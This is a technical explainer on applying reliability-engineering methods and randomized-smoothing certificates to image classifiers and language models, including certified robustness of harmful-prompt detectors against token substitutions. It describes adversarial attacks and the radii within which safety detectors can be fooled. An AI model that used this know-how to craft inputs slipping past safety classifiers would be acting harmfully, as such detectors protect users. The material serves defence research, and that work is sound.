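# Applying design points and noise smoothing to the text inputs and internal activations of language models

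## Design points, Gaussian noise and what a language model takes in

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The failures that worry its developers most, such as giving dangerous instructions to someone who asks in the right way, can be so rare that ordinary testing never finds them. Structural engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. Bridges and slopes fail too rarely for engineers to count the failures, so they compute the probability from a model of the structure, and their main shortcut is to look for the most probable way for it to fail. Researchers later used the same geometry to connect an image classifier's error rate on noisy images with the distance to the nearest image it misclassifies. Applying this geometry to language models raises a problem because it needs continuous coordinates, and text comes in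 discrete units.

### The design point and the first-order estimate

The engineering methods start from a vector x of uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, and a function g(x) that is positive where the system is safe and zero or negative where it fails. The points where it fails form the failure set, and the surface where g(x) = 0 is the failure boundary. The failure probability is the integral of the probability density of x over the failure set. Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2024), in *UQ[py]Lab user manual*, a guide to reliability software from ETH Zurich, say the probabilities of interest are usually between one in a hundred and one in a hundred million.

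Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates a failure probability P by drawing N random values of x and counting failures. The estimate's relative error is √((1 − P)/(NP)), so estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 draws, and one in a million takes about 100 million. This is infeasible when each draw requires a long computation.

The first-order reliability method (FORM) avoids most of the sampling. It begins with a change of variables that turns x into a vector u of independent standard normal coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one. The density of u is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin and falls off quickly, so the failing point nearest the origin is also the failing point with the highest density. Engineers call it the design point, or most probable failure point, and its distance from the origin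 is the reliability index β. FORM then replaces the failure boundary with a flat plane that touches it at the design point. Any projection of a standard normal vector onto a single direction is itself standard normal, so the probability of landing beyond a plane at distance β is

P ≈ Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A β of 2.33 corresponds to a failure probability of 1%, and a β of 4.75 to one in a million.

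Finding the design point is an optimization problem. At the solution, the line from the origin meets the boundary at a right angle, and the standard algorithm uses this fact. Starting from the origin, it approximates g by a linear function at the current point, moves to the point nearest the origin where that linear function equals zero, and repeats until the points converge. This usually requires few evaluations of g, but it also requires gradients.

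The design point can also be used for importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then reweights each draw to correct for the change. A normal distribution centred on the design point u\* is a convenient choice. If the boundary is flat, half of the draws fail, and each failing draw u counts with weight exp(β²/2 − u·u\*). For a flat boundary and a probability of one in a million, about 500 draws give 10% accuracy, whatever the number of coordinates, while plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million. The search for the design point can be imprecise because the reweighting corrects for where the draws are centred. Marelli and colleagues note that even an approximate design point can speed up convergence considerably.

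FORM relies on continuous coordinates, a Gaussian density after the change of variables, and a boundary that is nearly flat around the design point. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) adds the practical condition that the output of g should behave well. The failure probability depends only on whether each point is a failure, and many different functions g can describe the same failure set. But the search for the design point uses the values and slopes of g. Most approximation methods stop working where the output jumps or is only "failed" or "safe". A search from the origin can also find one design point and miss another that is just as close.

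The methods agree well where their conditions hold. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026) used 200 standard normal variables to describe how soil strength varied in a three-metre slope. FORM (run on fast approximations of the slope model), importance sampling and Monte Carlo gave consistent failure probabilities down to one in a thousand. They also found that a 3% scatter in the computed safety factor can double a probability of that size, because a small shift of the boundary changes a probability in the tail of a normal distribution by a large factor.

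Flatness is a demanding condition when there are many coordinates. A sample from a standard normal in n dimensions lies about √n from the origin, so the boundary has to stay close to its tangent plane that far out, well away from the design point. For example, with n = 3,072 (the number of values in a small colour image) and β = 2.33, a flat boundary gives a failure probability of 1%. If the boundary instead bends away from the origin with a curvature of 0.001 in each of the other 3,071 directions, which is the curvature of a sphere of radius 1,000, a typical sample meets it about 1.5 units further out and the probability drops to about 0.006%. If it bends the other way by the same amount, the probability rises to about 21%. The design point and β are the same in all three cases. A second-order method (SORM) used by engineers multiplies Φ(−β) by a correction for curvature, but it needs the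 second derivatives of g at the design point, and Marelli and colleagues warn that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of variables.

So there was little reason to expect a flat-boundary formula to describe image classifiers. Their inputs have thousands of coordinates, and training does not guarantee that their boundaries have any particular shape.

### Error rates in noise and the nearest error

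An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Such examples puzzled researchers because classifiers that fail on these small, often invisible alterations cope with far larger random disturbances. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that the input's dimension explains how both can be true.

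Take a correctly classified image x₀ and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose the failure set is a half-space, that is, everything on the far side of a plane at distance d from x₀. Write the noisy image as x₀ + σz, with z standard normal, and let w be the unit vector that points from x₀ straight at the plane. The noisy image is an error when σ(w·z) ≥ d. Since w·z is a single standard normal variable, this happens with probability

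μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is FORM in other units. The origin is the clean image, the design point is the nearest error, and β is d/σ.

Ford and colleagues work through the case of a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1. If its boundary is flat, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. That distance does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but a typical noisy image lies about σ√n from the original. In three dimensions this is 0.17, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is 5.54, more than twenty times as far away as the nearest error.

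To see whether real networks behave this way, they found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error they could find. Computing the true nearest error is infeasible, so they searched with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss while keeping the total change within a limit. The distances are therefore upper bounds. They used test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The networks included some trained ordinarily, some trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially, which means that each training step included newly found adversarial examples.

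Most of the results lay close to the line for a linear model. The evidence is a plot, with no statistic of fit. It makes the formula look more accurate than a plot of single images would, because each point shows the medians of 50 images and the attack stopped at a distance of 1. Still, the rough agreement held for two datasets and for both ordinary and noise-trained networks. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, with errors further away than its noise performance would predict.

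MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a clear exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary one (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold pixel values, which gives a decision boundary that is far from flat.

The prediction can be coarse for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The half-space formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label evidently doesn't indicate how close another may be. For a CIFAR-10 image that was classified as "frog" in 0.21% of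 noisy copies at σ = 0.04, the formula gives 0.115 (Ford and colleagues print 0.081), while the attack found a frog at 0.159. For both the poodle and the frog, the predicted distance is off by tens of percent, which in a normal tail can change the probability by a factor of ten or more.

The nearest error need not be at the distance given by the half-space formula. Suppose the failure set were everything more than 5.71 from x₀. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, that set would also contain about 1% of noisy images, but its nearest point would be 5.71 away instead of the 0.23 that the formula gives. The formula's agreement with results for image networks is an empirical finding about the shape of their boundaries, and it would have to be established separately for any other kind of model.

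The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for every shape, but it applies to the noisy images rather than the clean one. The median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and only a half-space reaches that maximum. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error for any classifier. In the example with the shell, the median distance is about 0.17. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the maximum, so only reducing the error rate in noise could move errors much further from noisy images.

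### A guarantee built on the same half-space

A distance estimated by an attack is no proof that nothing closer exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a proof by changing the classifier. Given any base classifier f, they define a smoothed classifier whose answer at x is the class that f returns most often on copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This procedure is randomized smoothing. If f returns the top class with probability at least p, and there are two classes, then the smoothed answer provably stays the same under every perturbation of length less than

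R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Such a proof is called a certificate, and R is its radius. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, R = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23, which equals the distance to the nearest error in the earlier example. The two formulas are equivalent because an error rate of μ means a success rate of p = 1 − μ, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) = −Φ⁻¹(μ).

The coincidence has a reason, and it lies in the proof. Fix a perturbation δ. All that one knows about f is that it returns the top class on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues look for the worst f consistent with that knowledge, the one for which the top class loses the most ground when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ. An argument in the style of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this half-space the top class keeps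 a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the votes after the move. That share stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

FORM treats the boundary as flat, an approximation that can be badly wrong in either direction. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the least favourable case, so the guarantee needs no assumption about f. The radius is also the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, since for any longer perturbation some classifier with those shares changes its answer.

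The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier f, which may well have an error at distance 0.01 from x. As long as such errors have little probability under the noise, they do not change the outcome of the vote, but they can still affect anyone who uses f on its own. If f is linear, the two classifiers coincide, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

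With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling and use a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B in the formula. The certificate then holds with a chosen high probability.

On ImageNet, the method certified the correct answer for 49% of test images against perturbations of length up to 0.5, using σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy was 37% at length 1.0 (enough to change ten pixels by 80 steps out of 255) and 12% at 3.0. The radius of 3.0 needed σ = 1.00, which lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 67% to 44%. To certify a length of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the winning class needs about 97.7% of the votes when all the others go to a single rival. So the method works only as well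 as the base classifier does in heavy noise, and the noise has to be much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

### Using an attack to place the sampler

An adversarial attack that finds the error nearest to an input has found the design point, which is the first half of a reliability calculation. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use attacks to locate the vulnerable regions around an input, then steer an importance sampler towards those regions to estimate the probability that a network fails when the input is randomly disturbed. They compare their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its sampling distribution step by step without an attack. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method accurately estimated the failure probabilities of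 a variety of networks.

*Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the defence company Thales, offers plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling for networks with noisy inputs. The last two require a search for the most probable failure point. The user can run this search with either a Newton-type method of the kind engineers use or an off-the-shelf adversarial attack.

Tit and Furon concede that their method depends on the quality of the attack. If the attack misses the nearest failure, the sampler concentrates on the wrong region, and the estimate can be too low with no visible sign of error. They also concede that the method cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, whereas an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Gerasimov and Vořechovský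 note that the variance of basic importance sampling explodes in high dimension. The curvature example above suggests one way a sampler centred on a single design point could go wrong, which is by drawing samples around a point that no longer represents where failures happen.

Other work has tried to avoid one or the other of these limits. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) replaces the attack with mixed integer programming, an exact optimization technique, and looks for a set of "dominating points", the counterpart of design points in the theory of large deviations. This removes the dependence on a lucky attack, but exact optimization over a network has so far scaled poorly. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact verification method that had scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical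 Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use no design point. Their importance splitting method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, and they ran it on large networks, but it answers a narrower question, whether the failure probability lies below a critical level. Tit's doctoral thesis at the University of Rennes, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also reports that the classical methods are difficult to apply to the high-dimensional data of deep learning.

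### From tokens to output scores

Design points and noise smoothing suit images because a slightly noisy image is still an image. Whether they suit a language model depends on where in the computation one adds the noise.

A prompt first goes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of twenty tokens, but the space is discrete. There is nothing halfway between token 4,017 and token 4,018, and adjacent numbers don't indicate related words. One therefore cannot add Gaussian noise to a token or take a gradient with respect to it. Texts have probabilities but no density over a continuous space, so they have no β in the engineers' sense.

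The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, so it is possible to compute gradients and add Gaussian noise there. Only 100,000 points in that space, one for each vocabulary entry, correspond to text a user can type. A noisy embedding almost surely matches none of them, so no prompt can produce it, although the network can still process it.

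Starting from the embeddings, each layer of the network computes new vectors, called activations. The most important ones here make up the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Activations are continuous functions of the embeddings, so they change gradually as an embedding changes, and a search for the nearest failing activation can follow gradients just as it does for images. But there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so they produce only finitely many activations, and adding Gaussian noise to one of these nearly always gives a vector that no text produces. The distances between the activations of real prompts, and the later layers' responses to the vectors in between, have to be measured.

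At the last position, the network turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The scores and probabilities are continuous. The model then returns to a discrete space by picking one token, usually at random according to those probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs again.

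The failure set also depends on the choice of output. If failure means that the finished answer contains something harmful, a judge gives a yes or no, which a gradient search cannot use. Failure can instead mean that the model assigns more than a certain probability to one particular harmful answer. That probability varies continuously with the embeddings and activations, so g has a gradient that the search can follow. The second definition is easier to work with, but it covers only harmful answers that someone has specified in advance.

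A guarantee like that of Cohen and colleagues for the tokens themselves needs a different kind of noise, such as random word substitution. It also needs a different measure of distance, such as the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two texts of equal length differ.

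## Proving robustness with random word substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing to text by randomly replacing words with similar ones instead of adding Gaussian noise. For many sentences, the method can prove that no choice of synonyms would change the smoothed classifier's answer. Without such protection, BERT, an early pretrained language model, classified 91% of film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after an attack replaced words with synonyms chosen to cause errors.

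### How SAFER certifies a sentence

The method assumes that the attacker may replace up to R words of a sentence with members of their synonym sets. The synonym set of a word x contains x and all words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the vector of x. The vectors come from GloVe, a published table computed from which words occur together, and are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Checking every version of a sentence is infeasible, since a thirty-word sentence with five options per word has about 10²¹ versions.

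Each word also has a second, usually larger set, called the perturbation set, which the noise draws from. To build it for a word x, Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms (synonyms of x, synonyms of those, and so on) and keep the K words closest to x (K = 100 by default), or all the words they reach if there are fewer than K. The noise independently replaces each word of the sentence with a uniformly random member of its perturbation set. The score of a class is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier puts in that class, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest score.

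Now suppose the attacker swaps "good" for "great". The two words have different perturbation sets, but the sets may have most of their members in common. If 95 of the 100 words that can replace "good" can also replace "great", the overlap is 0.95. For each word x, let q be the smallest overlap between its perturbation set and that of any of its synonyms. When the attacker swaps several words, the overlaps multiply, so at least a share q₁q₂⋯q_R of the noisy copies of the original sentence could equally have come from the altered one. These shared copies are just as likely under either sentence, and the base classifier gives the same answer to the same text. Only the remaining copies can make a difference. No score can therefore move by more than

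1 − q₁q₂⋯q_R,

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. An attack could lower the top score by this amount and raise the runner-up by the same amount, so the certificate requires a gap between the two scores of more than 2(1 − q₁q₂⋯q_R).

With an overlap of 0.95 per word, two substitutions can move a score by at most 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the gap must exceed twice that, or 0.195. Ten substitutions need a gap above 0.803. Fourteen would need a gap above 1.02, which is impossible because scores lie between 0 and 1, so even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to that many. In practice, thirteen is impossible too, because Ye and colleagues estimate the scores from 5,000 noisy copies, and for two classes their 99% confidence margin adds about 0.046 to the required gap.

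The way the perturbation sets are built makes it possible to certify even film reviews, which average 215 words in the IMDB collection that Ye and colleagues used. They let the attacker change every word at once, so a certificate for a review of that length requires the product of all 215 overlaps to exceed one half, which means a geometric mean above 0.9968. A word without synonyms cannot be swapped, so it does not lower the product. If a chain of synonyms has no more than K words, all of its members share one perturbation set, and their overlap is exactly 1. If "good" and "great" belong to such a chain, the noise erases any difference between them before the classifier sees the text.

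Raising K makes such free swaps more common, but it also lets the noise bring in words that are only distantly related to the original. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on IMDB with a small convolutional network (CNN), a type of classifier that looks at short runs of words:

| Size of perturbation set, K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
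| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000, almost every review that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly also has a certificate, but the noise reduces the classifier's accuracy by about a fifth.

With BERT as the base classifier and K = 100, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Two earlier certified methods, which pass a range of possible word vectors through the network layer by layer, had reached 79.74% and 78.74% with a CNN. Those methods could not be applied to BERT, whereas SAFER needs only the base classifier's predictions. On Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy with a CNN was 24.92%, against 14.00% and 12.36% for the earlier methods. The IMDB result was impressive in 2020, but the task is a choice between positive and negative on long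 texts with many redundant cues. The Amazon result better shows how quickly the guarantee weakens on a harder task.

### Why the guarantee is not a radius

SAFER's bound and the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the votes, both come from searching for the worst classifier that fits the observed votes, though the formulas look quite different. That classifier depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a noisy copy under the original input with its probability under the altered one.

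With Gaussian noise, the ratio of a noisy copy's probability under the altered input to its probability under the original changes smoothly along the line between the two inputs and is constant on every plane at right angles to that line, so the worst case is a half-space. With SAFER's uniform word noise, this ratio takes only three values. It is 0 for copies that only the original sentence could have produced, 1 for copies that either could have produced, and infinite for copies that only the altered sentence could have produced.

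Ye and colleagues use this to construct the worst case. Their classifier assigns the top class to the copies that only the original could produce, as far as the observed score allows, and the runner-up to those that only the altered sentence could produce. It divides the shared copies in any way that reproduces the observed scores. When the attacker makes the swap, the top class loses everything it held outside the shared copies. The classifier's boundary depends on which word lists a text can be built from, so it is not a half-space. Because the shared copies all have a ratio of 1, many classifiers are equally bad. The noise also makes every possible noisy copy equally probable, so no failing copy is more probable than another, and there is no equivalent of the design point.

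As a result, SAFER's guarantee in the example above stops at thirteen substitutions even when p equals 1, while the Gaussian radius grows without bound as p approaches 1. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, found the same kind of limit in a continuous space. They add uniform noise between −γ and γ to every coordinate of an input and measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes. The certified radius is γ(2p − 1), which cannot exceed γ. The limit comes from the noise having a limited range, so it would appear in images as well as in text.

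Their main result covers discrete inputs under noise that can reach everything. Each position in a sequence keeps its symbol with probability 1 − λ, and otherwise changes to one of the other V − 1 symbols, chosen at random. If a noisy copy differs from the original sequence in u positions and from the altered one in v, it is

((1 − λ)(V − 1)/λ)^(v − u)

times as likely under the original as under the altered sequence. The ratio now has many possible values, all of them finite. To find the guaranteed score, one sorts the noisy copies by this ratio, starting with those that most favour the original, and gives the winning class to copies from the top of the list until its observed share p is used up. The probability of the same copies under the altered sequence is the lowest share that the class could have after the attack. By symmetry this depends only on how many positions the attacker changed,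 so the result is a whole-number radius in Hamming distance. If keeping a symbol is likelier than changing it to any particular other one, the most probable failing text under this noise is the one with the fewest changed positions, though many texts may tie.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show that the same sorting procedure yields the Gaussian formula when the noise is Gaussian. Text has no formula that is as easy to invert, because groups of noisy copies with equal ratios make the list advance in jumps, and the last group usually has to be split. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, found that adding a continuous input alongside the text, such as an image with Gaussian noise, breaks the ties and restores an equation with a single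 solution.

Lee and colleagues call their certificate "tight", which means only that, like the Gaussian radius, it is the best guarantee possible from the vote shares alone. The same is true of SAFER's bound. A particular network can be much more robust than the certificate guarantees, and Lee and colleagues measured the gap in one case. They reduced MNIST digits to black and white pixels and tried every possible change of one or two pixels on a smoothed network. The certificate covered 92.1% of the test images against one changed pixel, while the exhaustive search found that 95.4% were safe. For two pixels, the certificate covered 77.4%, while the search found that 92.6% were safe. The gap grows quickly because the bound has to hold for every conceivable classifier, including ones that no training procedure would produce.

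Digits in black and white have only two symbols per position, and the size of the vocabulary turns out to matter a great deal. Take λ = 0.2 and a class that wins 95% of the votes. With two symbols, the formula guarantees the class 80% of the votes after one change, a comfortable majority. With 50,000 symbols it guarantees only 15%. The noise almost never turns the original word into the attacker's word or the reverse, so the worst classifier can reserve its correct answers for copies that keep the original word. For a large vocabulary and k changed positions, the guaranteed share is roughly

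p − (1 − λᵏ).

A majority vote can certify even one changed word only if the noise replaces more than half of the text with random vocabulary, and few classifiers could accurately label what is left. SAFER avoids this problem by using a synonym table to restrict both the attacker and the noise to related words.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the table but drops the equal probabilities. It ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and lowers the probability of a replacement in steps down the ranking, so that "good" becomes "excellent" more often than "admirable". The size of an attack is the total number of ranks it moves the words, and the certified distance again grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. With lists of 250 synonyms and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula gives a distance of about 196 rank steps, slightly less than the up to 200 steps it takes to swap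 every word of a 50-word text for one of its four closest synonyms. In a comparison with SAFER across three datasets, two models and three noise levels, Text-CRS had the higher certified accuracy in 17 of the 18 settings, usually by one to four percentage points.

### Whether the synonym table is right

All of this assumes that the table lists the changes that matter. A table can include words that change the meaning or leave out changes that an attacker would make.

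Two papers give good evidence of the first problem. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the changes often did not preserve the meaning and that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. When they raised the attacks' similarity thresholds for words and sentences to the levels people considered acceptable, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the substituted word preserved the meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

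Part of the difficulty is that a word's synonyms depend on its meaning in the sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) traces many invalid substitutions to this. WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the attacks use them without checking which sense applies. Filtering by the similarity of word or sentence vectors, as SAFER's table does for words, does not reliably remove the invalid substitutions.

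The problem persists with newer models. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) measures how automatic changes to student answers affect a language model's grading. Synonym substitution harmed the grading most, more than typing or scanning errors did, while paraphrasing had little effect or even helped slightly. In two answers that the model wrongly marked down, the substitution had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. Since paraphrasing did little harm, the model was probably reacting at least partly to bad synonyms.

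A table that lists too many substitutes doesn't invalidate the proof. A certificate against a hundred substitutes, twenty of them wrong, still covers the eighty that are right. But the wrong ones widen the noise, which lowers accuracy, and where a substitution changes the correct answer, the classifier has to ignore that change to be certified. The studies above also suggest that the original threat was smaller than BERT's fall from 91% to 20.1% implies, since some of the altered reviews may no longer have meant the same thing.

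Zhang and colleagues offer contrary evidence. They used ChatGPT (a version from March 2023) to rate whether successful adversarial texts were similar in meaning to the originals. It rated 73% as similar, on average across five attacks. For TextFooler, a synonym attack, the figure ranged from 58% on short news items to 85% on film reviews. These ratings are weaker evidence than human ratings. The texts had already passed an automatic similarity filter, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher figures for long texts to the difficulty of spotting small changes in them. Still, the results make it unlikely that synonym attacks are merely an artefact of bad word lists.

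The second problem, missing entries, is harder to solve because the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the table. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a general "unknown word" symbol to every synonym set, but they call this approach naive and leave better procedures to later work. In practice, smoothing gives some protection against changes outside the table. When Zhang and colleagues ran SAFER on texts that had fooled an unprotected model, it correctly classified an average of 80.0% of those with reordered words, 71.8% of those with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of those with deleted words. None of these results came with a proof, and an attacker who targeted the smoothed classifier directly could presumably fool it more often.

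### Substitution certificates for large language models

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to filter out bad synonyms. It first asks a language model to rank the input's words by importance and discards the least important. It then picks random positions, replaces the words there with synonyms from WordNet and other lists, and repeats this 1,000 times. A second model converts the resulting texts into vectors, a clustering algorithm groups them by meaning, and only texts in the largest group count in the vote. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and it is about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method because it doesn't use a language model to make the replacements, as that method did.

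When an attacker changes d of a text's n words and the noise leaves s of the n words in place, the certificate limits how far a score can move to γΔ. Here Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s) is the chance that at least one changed word is among those left in place, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how often such a word changes the answer. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 3.51 on AG News (short news items) and 1.16 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Without the clustering step, the figures were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so clustering contributed rather little. The best competing method reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92.

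These radii are not proven in the way SAFER's are. Wang and colleagues define γ as a worst case over all sentences and all choices of positions. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same text, γ is therefore 1 if even one change flips one answer. Their calculations instead set γ to the winning class's own score, which relies on an independence assumption that an attacker has no reason to satisfy. For twenty words with five left in place and two changed, Δ is 0.447. In a two-class task, a strict certificate then needs a winning score of 0.947, while 0.905 is enough under the approximation.

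The proof also assumes that a changed word has no influence once the noise has replaced it. This holds if the replacement depends only on the remaining words, but a synonym looked up for the replaced word depends on that word. SAFER's overlap term accounts for this dependence. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker who alters the full text could change which words remain after shortening.

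CluCERT did hold up better than competing methods in actual attacks. On the open model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded against 29.8% of AG News items with CluCERT, compared with 47.1% and 34.4% with the two other smoothing methods. These rates are a useful measure of robustness whether or not one accepts the certificate.

Chen and colleagues instead drop the table and let the attacker replace a token with any other in the vocabulary. They use the uniform noise that Lee and colleagues analysed, and they certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to flag harmful prompts. Since a majority vote would certify almost nothing with such a large vocabulary, the smoothed detector flags a prompt if the base detector flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts, and they say that it does not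 provide an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

They tested 50 harmful requests, making a million noisy copies of each with noise that replaced one token in ten. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o, 1.86 for Llama-2-7B, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. The approximate formula above explains why the numbers are so small. Certifying two replaced tokens requires the detector to flag just over 99% of the noisy copies, and certifying three requires just over 99.9%. Five cannot be certified with a million copies, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold. For the same reason, raising the threshold to 0.1 eliminates the certificates, as Chen and colleagues found when they recalculated a sample of their results.

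A much larger radius would make little sense for short prompts. If a request is harmful only because it names both an action and a target, replacing those two words makes it harmless, and the detector's answer should be allowed to change. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens can be replaced in each prompt before it could become harmless. The average was 2.12, barely above the radius for GPT-4o. The noise imposes nearly the same limit. When the harm depends on K tokens, a share λᴷ of the noisy copies loses all of them, so a detector that responds to meaning flags at most 1 − λᴷ of the copies, just short of what a certificate for K changes requires.

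The two limits diverge with longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times in one prompt, the estimated limit of meaning rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B rose only to 3.94, close to the maximum of four that the threshold allows. Noise that replaced a quarter of the tokens raised the radius to 6.62.

Delattre and colleagues obtained similar figures for LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies text-image pairs as safe or unsafe. Smoothing the text alone gave an average radius of 1.02 tokens on the examples they could certify, and a joint guarantee for text and image lowered it to 0.33. They attribute these small radii to the prompts, because changing one or two tokens often turns an unsafe request into a safe one.

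## Proving robustness with masking, deletion and embedding noise

Random replacement works poorly with a large vocabulary because the classifier cannot distinguish the original words from the random ones. Masking words with a neutral symbol or deleting them avoids this problem. Neither method needs a synonym table, so the certificates cover any replacement word, including misspellings.

### Masking

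*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed the idea for images. The method randomly keeps k of an image's d pixels and replaces the others with a symbol that means "no information". A base classifier trained on such images then labels many noisy copies of the input, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

Suppose an attacker has changed ρ pixels. A copy that hides all of them is identical to a copy of the original image, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed pixel can differ, and their share is

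Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items from n. No score can move by more than Δ, so a class with score p keeps its majority if p − Δ > 0.5.

For a text of 100 tokens of which the noise keeps 10, let the attacker change 5. The noise hides the first changed token with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99 if it has hidden the first, and so on. It hides all five with probability

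(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584.

So Δ is 0.416, and in a two-class task the certificate requires a score above 0.916. In *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) require a gap of more than 2Δ, here 0.832, between the two highest scores. With many classes, a score of 0.88 is enough if the runner-up has 0.04. They also prove that no larger radius can be certified without assumptions about the base classifier.

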